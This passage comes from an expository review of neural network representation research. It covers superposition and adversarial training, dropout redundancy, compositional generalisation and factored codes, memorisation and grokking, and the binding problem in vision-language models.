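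They couldn't think of another reason for this difference, but there are some. If adversarial training made the activations vary mostly along a few directions, an SAE could reconstruct them more easily even if no features had overlapped before. Also, the experiment shows only that robustness affects the proxy, not that superposition affects robustness.

In a further experiment on the last stage of ResNet-18, clean images activated about 126 SAE latents on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features, but images from a simpler attack with only one gradient step activated 128. The SAE could also be responding to unfamiliar activations that its latents describe poorly.

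### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should generally reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction by counting effective features with F, the entropy-based count used to compute their measure ψ. They trained networks of several widths on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, against attacks of increasing strength.

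Whether adversarial training increased or decreased the number of effective features depended on the task and the network's width. When a network had to distinguish only two classes, the number often rose, at most doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call these two regimes scarcity and abundance. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity must discard some.

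In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. The increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

The pattern has exceptions. In some three-class tasks, weak adversarial training added features and stronger adversarial training removed them. Some fully connected networks also had fewer features with two classes than with three.

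These findings conflict more with the simple rule that robust networks have fewer features than with the claim that overlap causes vulnerability. A wide layer can gain features without making them overlap. For example, if F rose from 50 to 100 in a layer of 512 neurons, ψ would rise only from about 0.1 to 0.2. Bereska and colleagues mostly report changes relative to the network before adversarial training, so readers can't tell whether that original network had more features than neurons.

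The two proxies could also lead to different conclusions about the same network. F depends on how evenly a network uses its latents over many inputs, while reconstruction error depends on how well a few latents can describe each input. Suppose three latents have shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so F is about 1.5. If adversarial training evened out the shares, F would double to 3 without any new features. If each input also needed fewer latents, the reconstruction error would fall. Bereska and colleagues would then report more features, while Gorton and Lewis would report less superposition.

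Differences in SAE training could have a similar effect. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations first, a step that Bereska and colleagues don't list in their settings. If adversarial training makes activations larger, the same sparsity penalty has less effect on them and more latents can stay active. Bereska and colleagues also combined counts from clean and attacked inputs when they estimated trends. Attacks can activate extra latents, so some of the added features might come from the attacks rather than from a change in the network.

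The data and attacks differed too. The toy models had to reconstruct every feature through a narrow layer, so they could save space only by dropping some. A classifier with two classes and 512 neurons doesn't have this constraint. The two studies used ResNet-18 networks trained on different datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained against attacks of limited total length, while Bereska and colleagues probably limited the change to each pixel, judging by their settings.

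The difference in task and width probably explains why the toy models always lost features, because Bereska and colleagues saw the direction of the effect change across experiments that used the same proxy. It is less clear why the two ResNet-18 studies differ. Applying both proxies to the same networks, with the same data and attacks, would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

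### Noise

Random noise is a weaker test of overlap than an attack, because its effects on a readout mostly cancel. Features that are easier to separate might still help a network learn from noisy data. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on unlabeled images, then trained a linear classifier on its features using labels, some of which were wrong. They compared ordinary features with two kinds that tend to respond to a single concept. One kind came from training that doesn't allow negative activations, and the other was SAE latents.

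With correct labels for a hundred classes of ImageNet images, ordinary features, SAE latents and non-negative features all gave between 66% and 67% accuracy. When 90% of the labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features, 45.9% with SAE latents and 48.1% with non-negative features. The SAE latents and non-negative features were also more robust to random noise in the test images.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of superposition, because the alternative features are also sparser, which may stop the classifier from memorising wrong labels. In a related experiment with few training images, the network with non-negative features fitted its training data less well but did better on new images. Wrong labels also differ from adversarial attacks, because they affect what the classifier learns, whereas an attack exploits a trained network.

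### Damage and redundancy

Spreading a feature over many neurons helps most when neurons fail. Suppose each neuron independently has a 20% chance of failing. A feature stored in one neuron is then lost 20% of the time. If the feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons, its readout falls to about 0.8 of its original value, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so a threshold of 1/2 nearly always still detects it. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) makes a similar comparison and adds that duplicates can protect a local code. In the example above, three copies would all fail only 0.8% of the time.

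A redundant code holds fewer features than the layer has room for, so that if some neurons fail, the rest still contain enough information to recover the features. Spreading features across neurons isn't enough to achieve this. For example, a layer of 100 neurons can hold 100 orthogonal features, each spread over every neuron. If 20 neurons fail, the other 80 can't keep 100 directions orthogonal, and two features that didn't overlap before now typically overlap by 0.04. With 25 active features, the interference in each readout is typically about 0.2. Superposition packs in more features, which leaves less redundancy for a given width.

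Redundancy gives little protection against adversarial examples. An attacker changes the input, so all the neurons that carry a feature receive the change together.

Researchers study damage with dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of neurons at each step. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how much information survives N layers with dropout. If a layer can carry an amount C without dropout, and dropout removes a share D of its neurons, the surviving amounts are roughly

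without redundancy: C(1 − D)ᴺ

with redundancy: C(1 − D)

A code without redundancy loses information at every layer, while a redundant code carries less information to begin with but lets each layer correct the previous layer's errors. With 20% dropout and five layers, about 33% of C survives without redundancy and 80% survives with it. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that a redundant code with polysemantic neurons can recover from dropout, but neither a code with one neuron per feature nor a superposed code can.

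They also found signs of redundancy in trained networks. With more dropout, the activations varied mainly along fewer directions, especially in later layers. This doesn't show exactly how the networks corrected errors. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) also reports that dropout made hidden layers more redundant and less dependent on particular neurons.

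Redundant neurons can be monosemantic. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* found that more dropout led on average to more neurons that each responded to a single class, though some networks had almost none at any dropout rate. The task had only ten classes, so networks with many such neurons probably had several for each class.

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered their measure of superposition. They trained networks with up to 90% dropout on the task with three groups of four bits, and the number of effective features fell by up to half, most steeply in narrow networks. We might expect the measure to rise instead if dropout makes neurons polysemantic by spreading features over them. Their explanation is that each feature takes up more of the layer when it has to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. This fits the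 toy model, where features share a fixed number of dimensions, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also describes.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment counted features without measuring how many neurons carried each one. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less of the task. A better test would compare networks with equal accuracy, remove neurons after training, and check whether the networks with fewer features recover a larger share of them.

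## Effects on generalisation

A network that represents colour and shape separately should be able to handle a blue square even if every square in its training data was red. It has learned blue from other objects and square from the red ones, so it only has to combine them. Correct behaviour on unseen combinations of parts that were each seen in training is called compositional generalisation. The hope of achieving it motivated much of the research on disentangling, but experiments have mostly failed to show this benefit. A recent theorem nevertheless shows that some networks need a factored code to generalise compositionally.

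### Tests with missing combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs on images with certain combinations of factor values removed, then tested whether the VAEs could reconstruct the removed images. The images came from dSprites, a collection of white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. In an easy test, the researchers divided each factor's values into three ranges and removed one of the 243 resulting combinations. In a harder one, they removed every image with a square in its right half, a sixth of the data. The training data still included squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on the right.

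All the networks passed the easier test, in which the images left out of training closely resembled ones that were included. They all failed the harder test, in which the training data had no squares on the right, however disentangled their latents were. The more disentangled networks replaced the square with the most similar shape they had seen on the right, while the others tended to draw a blob in the correct place. None of the networks had separated the factors perfectly, so the experiments also included a decoder trained on its own with the true factor values as input. Its average error was lower, but it still couldn't draw a square on the right.

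The encoder can fail as well. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, used a task that encourages disentangling more strongly. The network receives two images and the name of one factor, and has to draw the first image with that factor taken from the second. It combines the latents of the two images as

z = z₁ ⊙ (1 − c) + z₂ ⊙ c,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and c selects the latents to take from the second image. In the best networks, the latents matched the factors almost perfectly on the training combinations. But when these networks encoded a square on the right, its latents shifted towards those of shapes they had seen there. Networks trained on coloured 3D objects made similar mistakes, usually getting the colour right and the shape wrong.

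A code can be disentangled for every combination of factors in the training data but not for new ones, and a disentanglement score computed on the training data won't reveal this failure. Montero and colleagues found that success on new combinations depended on how many combinations were missing from training and on how the factors combined to produce the image.

A factored code might still help with tasks simpler than drawing an image. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, trained networks on a random 10% of the images in a dataset. They then fitted linear readouts for each factor, typically using 500 labelled images from that 10%, and tested them on new combinations of factors. Raising β, the weight on a penalty meant to encourage disentangling, made the readouts worse, and removing the penalty usually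 worked best. On dSprites, none of four standard disentanglement metrics correlated positively with accuracy on new combinations.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separating the factors, because a high β also reduces the information in the latents. But another result suggests that networks can generalise well without obvious factoring. The networks that generalised best encoded each image as a sequence of about ten discrete symbols. One dataset had seven factors with 100 values in total, so seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 would have been enough to name every value. The networks learned a more redundant code instead and still generalised well.

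### A decoder that mixes the factors again

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong in a decoder that receives perfect factors. Their network receives the x and y coordinates of a single blurred spot in separate neurons and has to draw the spot in a 28 × 28 image. The training data cover every value of x and every value of y, but include no spots centred in a large square in the middle of the image.

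The decoders received the coordinates in several encodings, including one neuron for each coordinate and a row of neurons for each, with only those near the correct position active. With every encoding, they drew accurate spots outside the central square but mostly failed inside it, where they drew several spots that lined up with either the correct x or the correct y.

These pictures are blends of memorised images. Liang and colleagues measured how similar each picture from the central region was to the pictures the network drew elsewhere, and found that the similarities followed a simple rule:

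K = a + b − ab

Here a is 1 if the two x-coordinates match and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for y. K is therefore 1 if either coordinate matches. For a spot at (14, 14), the network blends training images such as (14, 3), (14, 25) and (5, 14). It does use the two coordinates separately, but it combines them with OR where the task needs AND. (The researchers call this blending "superposition", but it has nothing to do with representing more features than dimensions.)

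They also measured how well each layer keeps the coordinates apart. Let u be the change in a layer's activations when x increases slightly, and v the change when y does. The score is

1 − |u · v| / (u · u + v · v),

which is 1 if the two changes are perpendicular and can't fall below 1/2. If u and v have the same length and are 60 degrees apart, it is 0.75. The score declined from layer to layer, and so did the accuracy of linear readouts for x and y. The decline was mostly gradual, but it was steeper in shallow networks with one input neuron for each coordinate, which have to expand two numbers into hundreds of pixels in only a few steps.

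The task doesn't require this decline. In a correct image, moving a round spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions, and a weighted sum of the pixels gives each coordinate exactly. A perfect decoder would therefore get the maximum score on both measures at its output, except for spots near the edge. The actual decoders lose the separation because they are trained only to produce the images in the training set, and many different mappings do that equally well.

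Liang and colleagues found two changes that restored generalisation. The first was to the architecture and the training loss. Each value of x and each value of y got its own 28 × 28 pattern near the start of the decoder, written as a sum of simple patterns:

W = λ₁v₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂u₂ᵀ + …

One penalty favoured solutions in which a few of the λs dominated, and another reduced variation among the entries of each v and u. With both penalties, the patterns became vertical and horizontal stripes, and the network drew correct spots in the missing region. Without them, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The penalty on variation helped much more than the other, but using both worked best.

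The second change added images of single stripes to the training data. Each stripe shows one coordinate, with the other input set to −1. A network trained only on stripes drew two crossed stripes when given both coordinates. When the training data also included some spots from outside the missing region, the network learned to draw single spots inside that region.

Two stripes of brightness 1 sum to 2 where they cross and 1 elsewhere along them, so the neuron for AND, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is active only where they cross. In the trained network, neurons in early layers responded in stripes and those in later layers responded in spots. The number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to the width of the image, compared with the cube of the width for spots alone.

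Stripes isolate the factors, but a stripe through the middle also lights up pixels that are nearly always dark in the original training data. Seeing bright pixels there could account for part of the benefit, though it isn't essential, since the network with penalties generalised without seeing any such images. The study covers only one very simple task and doesn't claim that either remedy will work everywhere.

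### When a factored code is necessary

A linear readout has fewer ways to mix factors than a decoder, so its generalisation depends more on the code itself. For example, a readout might learn to tell red from blue using three of these four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. In a local code, each object has its own neuron, so the missing object's neuron is never active in training and its weight stays at zero. Only the bias then affects the readout's decision about that object. The bias favours the colour that was more common in training, which is always the wrong colour for the missing object. If the red circle is missing, two of the three training objects are blue, so the readout classifies the red circle as blue.

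Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what kind of code lets such readouts succeed. They assume k concepts with n values each and a fixed encoder that turns each of the nᵏ combinations into a vector. A linear readout scores every value, and the highest score for each concept decides the answer. They require three properties:

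- Divisibility: for every combination, there is some vector that the readout would classify as that combination.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted training set classifies all the combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, so the last two properties do the real work. Uselis and colleagues proved that, for concepts with two values and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, these properties force every vector to be a sum,

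z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k,

in which uᵢ depends only on the value of concept i. Changing one concept must also move the vector at right angles to the change for any other concept. The converse holds too, so a code of this form is enough for linear readouts to generalise.

The theorem covers two families of training sets. The first contains every set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations. This is just over half of all combinations, so both values of each concept must appear. The second contains every set made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept.

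The proof is easiest to follow for the second family. Gradient descent converges to the readout with the widest margin, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. In each training set, one example differs from all the others in colour, so it lies on the edge of the margin. Every combination is that example in some training set, and stability requires the same readout for every set, so every combination lies on the edge. The score for colour therefore depends only on colour.

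Some more geometry shows that the shortest path across the margin from any object leads to the object that differs only in colour. These paths are all perpendicular to the colour boundary and equally long, so changing the colour always adds the same vector. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so it moves the object's vector parallel to the colour boundary, and therefore perpendicular to the colour change.

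### How much depends on stability

An example with two concepts is enough to show what stability adds. The red square is at the origin, changing red to blue adds a vector a of length 1, and changing square to circle adds a vector b of length 1. The blue circle is then at a + b, so the code is already a sum, and only the angle between a and b can vary. In both families, each training set now consists of any three of the four objects.

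Suppose the angle is 45 degrees and the red circle is missing from the training set. The widest margin for colour lies between the two squares, so the readout classifies an object as blue if it is more than halfway from the red square to the blue one, measured along a. The red circle is 0.71 of the way along, so the readout wrongly classifies it as blue. At 75 degrees, the red circle is only 0.26 of the way along, so the readout correctly classifies it as red, but with about half the margin it would have if the red circle had been in the training set.

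For all four training sets, every readout classifies every object correctly if the angle is between 60 and 120 degrees, so only stability requires exactly 90. Transferability also allows small departures from an exact sum, since moving one object slightly from the corner of a square causes no errors. The exact form in the theorem therefore comes from the stability requirement.

Dropping the transferability requirement as well leaves the representation much less constrained. Uselis and colleagues constructed codes from which a linear readout classifies two concepts perfectly, even though the best sum of separate parts for each concept explains as little as 32% of the variance. This is another reason not to infer a factored code from successful linear probes, at least if the probes were trained on all combinations of the concepts.

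The researchers describe stability as an idealisation. It concerns readouts retrained on a fixed encoder, whereas developers usually train an encoder once, on one dataset, and don't check what would happen with other datasets. Gradient descent also keeps pushing the probabilities of correctly classified examples towards 0 and 1, so the proof compares the final readouts at a fixed scale. An approximate version of the theorem would apply more directly to real networks, but the researchers leave it for future work.

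### The minimum number of dimensions

If linear readouts must classify every combination of k two-valued concepts, the layer needs at least k dimensions. Each concept's readout has a flat boundary, which is a straight line if the layer has two dimensions. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations. In general, k boundaries in fewer than k dimensions can't create 2ᵏ regions.

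The minimum number of dimensions doesn't depend on how many values each concept has, because a concept's values can all lie along one line. If value j is at position j, the readout can score it as 2jz − j² for an input at position z, so the value nearest to z scores highest. At z = 3, values 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Uselis and colleagues also considered readouts that must give one fixed score to every correct value and another to every incorrect one. For k concepts with n values each, this raises the minimum to 1 + k(n − 1). With ten concepts of ten values each, the minimum rises from 10 to 91.

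This bound limits a layer with d dimensions to d concepts only if the readouts have to handle every combination, including those in which all the features are active. A superposed code can represent more than d concepts because few features are active at once. It can generalise to new combinations if those are sparse too, and the guarantees of Garg and colleagues cover every combination of up to k active features, whether or not it occurred in training. A trained network may generalise less well than those constructions if its readouts rely on familiar contexts, as in the word model of Prieto and colleagues.

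### How factored vision models are

Uselis and colleagues measured how close pretrained vision models come to the ideal code. They studied CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images with captions, and DINO, which was trained on images alone. They estimated the part of a vector that represents a property such as red by averaging the vectors of all images with that property. They then added up the parts for each image and compared the sum with the image's actual vector, using only the directions that linear readouts rely on.

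The sums explained about 40–60% of the variance on three image datasets, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Changes in different concepts had an average absolute cosine between 0.09 and 0.12, against 0.32 in an untrained network. Changes within one concept were much more alike, with an average of about 0.54. The separation between concepts is far from complete, since two random directions in 768 dimensions, a common width for these models, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

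Linear readouts trained on 10% of the combinations were more accurate on unseen ones when the model's vectors were closer to sums of separate parts. This agrees with the theorem, but it doesn't show that a more factored code causes better generalisation, because a stronger model might both have a more factored code and generalise better. The combinations were also new only to the readouts, and the encoders may have seen similar ones in pretraining.

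### Changing disentanglement directly

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, found a similar correlation in vision transformers trained to judge whether two objects have the same shape and colour. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, but each shape appeared in only two colours during training. The team looked for separate subspaces for shape and colour, replaced the contents of one with those from another image, and checked whether the network's judgement changed as it should. Transformers in which this replacement worked more often were more accurate on new pairings of shape and colour.

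They were also more accurate on familiar pairings and on completely new shapes and colours, so the measure may partly reflect how well a network learned the task. A second experiment provides better evidence because it changed disentanglement directly. Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with an extra loss that made shape readable from one half of an early layer's dimensions and colour from the other half. They compared this loss with a second one that made the attention heads process each object before comparing them.

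| Extra loss | Accuracy on familiar pairings | Accuracy on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Separate subspaces for shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Attention within objects, then between them | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Disentangling shape and colour into separate subspaces raised accuracy on new pairings by 10 percentage points. But accuracy on familiar pairings rose by 18 points, so the gap between the two grew from 0.5 to 8.5 points. The network benefited mainly by learning the task better, rather than by transferring more of what it had learned. The loss on attention worked better for new pairings, although it did not directly push the network to separate shape from colour.

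In a harder task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, either "same" or "different". Either loss alone helped little, with accuracy on new pairings at 54% and 50%, but using both raised it to 77%. The network needed both a suitable code and later layers that used it properly.

Studies of factoring seem to disagree because it can be necessary for a linear readout to generalise to new combinations of factors, but insufficient for an image decoder. A linear readout adds up its inputs, so it can handle a factor in a new combination only if the factor contributes in roughly the same way as before, as it does in a factored code. An image decoder has many nonlinear layers, and training on some combinations doesn't determine what those layers do with the others.

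The encoder results of Montero and colleagues are also consistent with the theorem, because the encoder's code was no longer factored when the network was given new combinations. The results of Xu and colleagues do not contradict the theorem either. The theorem allows any rotation of a factored code, whereas common disentanglement metrics give higher scores when each factor has its own latent. In addition, no arrangement of the latents can recover information that a high β has removed.

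### Storing examples instead of features

A network can also fail to generalise because it has memorised its training examples. In the Anthropic study *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues examined this using Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They trained the model on fixed datasets of different sizes instead of an endless supply of new inputs. The inputs had thousands of sparse features, and the model's hidden layer had only two dimensions.

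When the dataset was small, the network stored data points in superposition. The activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon, while the feature directions had no clear pattern. When the dataset was large, the network stored features in superposition instead, and the feature directions formed a polygon while the activations of the examples were scattered.

The same equations allow both solutions. Suppose each example has ten active features out of 10,000. Only about one pair of examples in a hundred then shares a feature, so the input vectors x₁, x₂, … are nearly perpendicular. If we scale them to length 1, the network can give each example t its own direction hₜ by setting

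W = h₁x₁ᵀ + h₂x₂ᵀ + …

The activation for example t is then Wxₜ = hₜ, and the reconstruction before the bias and ReLU is

Wᵀhₜ = xₜ(hₜ · hₜ) + Σ xₛ(hₛ · hₜ),

where the sum runs over the other examples. This is the usual interference formula with whole examples in place of features. Examples suit superposition particularly well because only one is ever present at a time. But each new example needs a direction of its own, so memorisation becomes harder as the dataset grows, whereas the number of features stays the same.

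This model's error on new inputs peaked between the two regimes, where the network changed from storing examples to storing features. At that point, the dataset was too large to memorise well and too small for the network to learn the features. Such a peak is part of double descent, in which the error on new inputs falls, rises and then falls again as the dataset or the network grows.

A memorised example is an extreme kind of joint feature because it represents one complete combination of everything in the input. It helps the network recognise that input again but helps little with new combinations, much like the blended pictures of Liang and colleagues. The networks that learned general features also used superposition, so superposition itself doesn't cause this failure.

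### A fall in features during grokking

Bereska and colleagues counted a network's effective features during grokking, when a network suddenly improves on new data long after fitting its training data. The count fell sharply when the network began to generalise.

We would expect this if the network replaced many special cases with a few reusable features. Such a change doesn't always reduce superposition, however. In the toy model, the network packed as much as it could into two dimensions both before and after the change. In grokking, the network may end up with more dimensions than its general solution needs.

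F is also an indirect measure of the change, since it can fall if the network keeps all its features but uses them less evenly. Researchers could test the explanation by checking what the latents respond to. If the network stops memorising, latents from before the transition should respond to single training examples, and latents from after it to properties that many examples share.

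## Representing several objects at once

Most scenes contain more than one object, so a network has to represent which features are present and which belong together. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Factored codes are especially prone to it because they reuse the same directions for every object.

### What a sum loses

Suppose a layer has one direction for each colour and each shape, and represents a scene by adding up the directions of all the features in it. A red circle with a blue square gives

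red + circle + blue + square,

and a blue circle with a red square gives

blue + circle + red + square.

Suppose a network represents a scene by adding up one direction for each colour and shape in it. A red square and a blue circle then give the same vector as a blue square and a red circle, so no later layer can tell the two scenes apart. This happens even if all four directions are at right angles, so a wider layer wouldn't help. With ten objects that all differ in colour and shape, the colours and shapes can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and all of those scenes share one vector.

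A joint code avoids the problem because "red circle" and "blue square" each have their own direction. But it needs a feature for every combination, and what a later layer learns about red circles doesn't carry over to red squares.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that the weakness and the benefit of a factored code have the same source. A shared direction for red lets a network generalise across red objects but also makes those objects interfere with one another. They conclude that binding errors are evidence of a factored code. But a joint code can also confuse objects if its directions overlap, so errors that recombine the features of objects in the scene are the best evidence.

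### Tensor products and slots

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed binding vectors by multiplying them. The tensor product a ⊗ b is a grid of numbers that contains every entry of a times every entry of b. Let red and circle both be (1, 0), and blue and square both be (0, 1). Then

red ⊗ circle + blue ⊗ square

is a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while

blue ⊗ circle + red ⊗ square

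has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). To find the shape of the red object, a later layer multiplies the grid by the vector for red, which picks out the top row. The result is (1, 0), a circle, in one scene and (0, 1), a square, in the other.

The grid has an entry for every combination of colour and shape, so it is as large as a joint code. Smolensky's scheme is more general than this example. It binds a role, such as "colour", to a filler, such as "red". But labelling each value with its attribute isn't enough, because adding two objects then gives

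colour ⊗ (red + blue) + shape ⊗ (circle + square),

which again loses the pairing. The roles have to distinguish the objects, for example by position:

left ⊗ (red + circle) + right ⊗ (blue + square).

If the role vectors are at right angles, each object gets its own slot, a separate subspace with room for all its features. The table compares the requirements when every factor has eight values.

| Code | Two factors | Three factors | Main drawback |
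|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of features | 16 dimensions | 24 | Loses which features belong together |
| Joint code or full tensor product | 64 | 512 | Size grows with the product of the factors |
| Four slots | 64 | 96 | Holds at most four objects |
| Compressed binding | Any width | Any width | Interference |

A code with slots still grows modestly, as the factored code does, but "red" has a different direction in each slot. A readout trained on one slot won't work on another unless the network shares weights between them. Transformers share weights between tokens, so they can use separate tokens as slots.

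### Compressed bindings

Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods that store structured data in vectors of a fixed length. They combine items by adding them, and bind an item to a role by changing its vector into a new one of the same length. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a simple version that uses two fixed matrices to represent an ordered pair of objects, x and y:

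r = Ax + By.

If A and B are random rotations, a feature with direction v points along Av when it belongs to the first object and along Bv when it belongs to the second. These directions are nearly at right angles, so a readout can identify which object has the feature. Swapping x and y gives a different vector.

The slots now share the same dimensions, so they interfere again. Suppose there are 1,000 possible features in random directions, each object has five of them, and the layer has 1,000 dimensions. Four objects have 20 active features between them, so the false signal in each readout is typically about √(20/1,000), or 0.14. With a threshold of 1/2, we would expect about one false positive among the nearly 4,000 readouts for absent features. With eight objects, the typical false signal is 0.2 and we would expect about 50 false positives. Separate slots with a dimension for every feature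 would have no interference, but they would need 4,000 dimensions for four objects and 8,000 for eight.

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculates that networks using such representations can store about half a bit per neuron. A thousand neurons could then hold about 500 bits, or at best 50 symbols from a vocabulary of 1,024.

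This kind of binding also complicates interpretability. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that an SAE would probably find v, Av and Bv as separate features, which they call echo features, even though all three stand for the same property in different places. Suppose each token's vector also carries a rotated copy of the previous token's vector. A probe for toxic text might learn the rotated direction, while the model's next word depends mostly on the original one. The probe would then detect toxicity well, but its direction would steer the model poorly.

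Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues looked for such operations in the smallest GPT-2 in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024). They tried to match each neuron's input weights with a plain sum of word vectors and attention outputs. For more than 80% of first-layer neurons, they found a sum whose cosine similarity to the weights was at least 0.5. One of these sums consisted largely of vectors for first names.

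Some of this similarity could be due to chance. Among 50,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the 40 closest to any target have a sum whose cosine with that target is about 0.6. Many of the sums have a coherent meaning, which is better evidence that GPT-2 adds up concept vectors, but this doesn't show that the model binds features to objects.

### The superposition catastrophe

Neuroscientists call the ambiguity of added patterns the superposition catastrophe, a term that goes back to Christoph von der Malsburg in 1986. "Superposition" here means that the patterns for several items are active in the same neurons at once, not that there are more features than dimensions. The catastrophe can therefore occur even in a layer with more neurons than features.

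In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained a recurrent network to hold several words in memory at once. The network developed units that each responded to one letter or one word, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words. One unit responded only to "cot" (Bowers, *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, 2017).

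In a follow-up study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested whether such networks could also recall new words. They built 1,000 possible words from ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten closing consonants. They then trained networks with 200 hidden units to repeat lists of up to nine words, using a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words. Both networks learned to recall familiar words, but only the one trained on 300 words could recall new ones.

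The small vocabulary only partly explains the failure. When Bowers and colleagues trained a network on the same 30 words one at a time, it eventually repeated 81% of new words correctly. They suggest that the network trained on lists of these words resolved ambiguous blends by guessing familiar words, so it failed on unfamiliar ones.

Only the network trained on lists from the larger vocabulary developed selective units. It had 33, covering 23 of the 30 letters, although many were only weakly selective. Removing a unit that switched on for a letter caused errors on about 25% of the words with that letter and on almost no other words.

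These letter units make it easy to tell which letters are present, but they form a factored code, so they can't by themselves distinguish the list "ban, cep" from "bap, cen". The network must have used other units, or differences in how strongly the letter units fired, to keep track of which letters went together. Units for whole words, like the one for "cot", bind the letters, but they are joint features and can't represent a new word.

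### Binding errors in vision-language models

Campbell and colleagues tested four vision-language models for binding errors: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All four always found a green circle among red ones, even with 50 distractors. To find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, a model has to combine colour and shape. Accuracy on this task was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

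In another test, the models described scenes with 8 to 15 objects. Errors increased with the number of triplets such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, whose features could recombine into a yellow X that isn't there. This pattern is good evidence of a binding problem because the errors depend on which features the objects share, as well as on how many objects there are.

Separating the objects also helped. When Campbell and colleagues divided a visual puzzle into three images, GPT-4v's accuracy at listing every object's features rose from 85% to 100%, and its accuracy on the puzzle rose from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 already scored 100% on both with a single image. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't indicate how often current models make such errors.

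The models also miscounted more often when all the objects looked alike. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem too, but swapping colours or shapes between identical objects would change nothing. The models more likely had trouble keeping the objects separate.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied how an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, encodes colour and shape. They showed it single letters in four shapes and four colours and compared its vectors for the sixteen combinations. In a factored code, letters that share a colour or a shape should be moderately similar, while in a joint code each combination should resemble only itself. The observed similarities correlated at 0.93 with the factored pattern and 0.63 with the joint one.

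A purely factored code would also have a correlation of 0.63 with the joint pattern, because the two ideal patterns resemble each other. This assumes that objects that share one feature have a similarity of 1/2 and those that share none have 0. The result is therefore not evidence of a joint component, at least for single objects.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then compared training the model to answer directly with training it to point, which meant writing down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Both versions learned to find a single target among 50 objects, but only the pointing version still worked when there were several targets, which should have been easier. In a model that could already point, attention moved from object to object. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with that for another changed the coordinates the model wrote.

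Pointing solves the binding problem by using time instead of extra dimensions. The model deals with objects one at a time, so it can reuse the same factored code for each, and the text provides a record. After training on at most ten objects, the pointing version also counted 11 to 15 objects well, while the direct version's accuracy dropped to zero on larger counts. That comparison is less informative about binding, because the direct version never had to give an answer above ten during training.

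Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models also bind an object's features using internal indices that represent its location, regardless of what those features are. These indices act as roles, such as "left" and "right", in a role-filler code. The paper traced binding errors to failures of these indices.

### How much binding information a model keeps

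Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much a vision model's activations reveal about which objects are present. If O lists the objects in a scene and Z is the model's representation, the binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z minus the uncertainty afterwards. They estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of a trained probe. A weak probe leaves too much uncertainty, so the method tends to underestimate the binding information.

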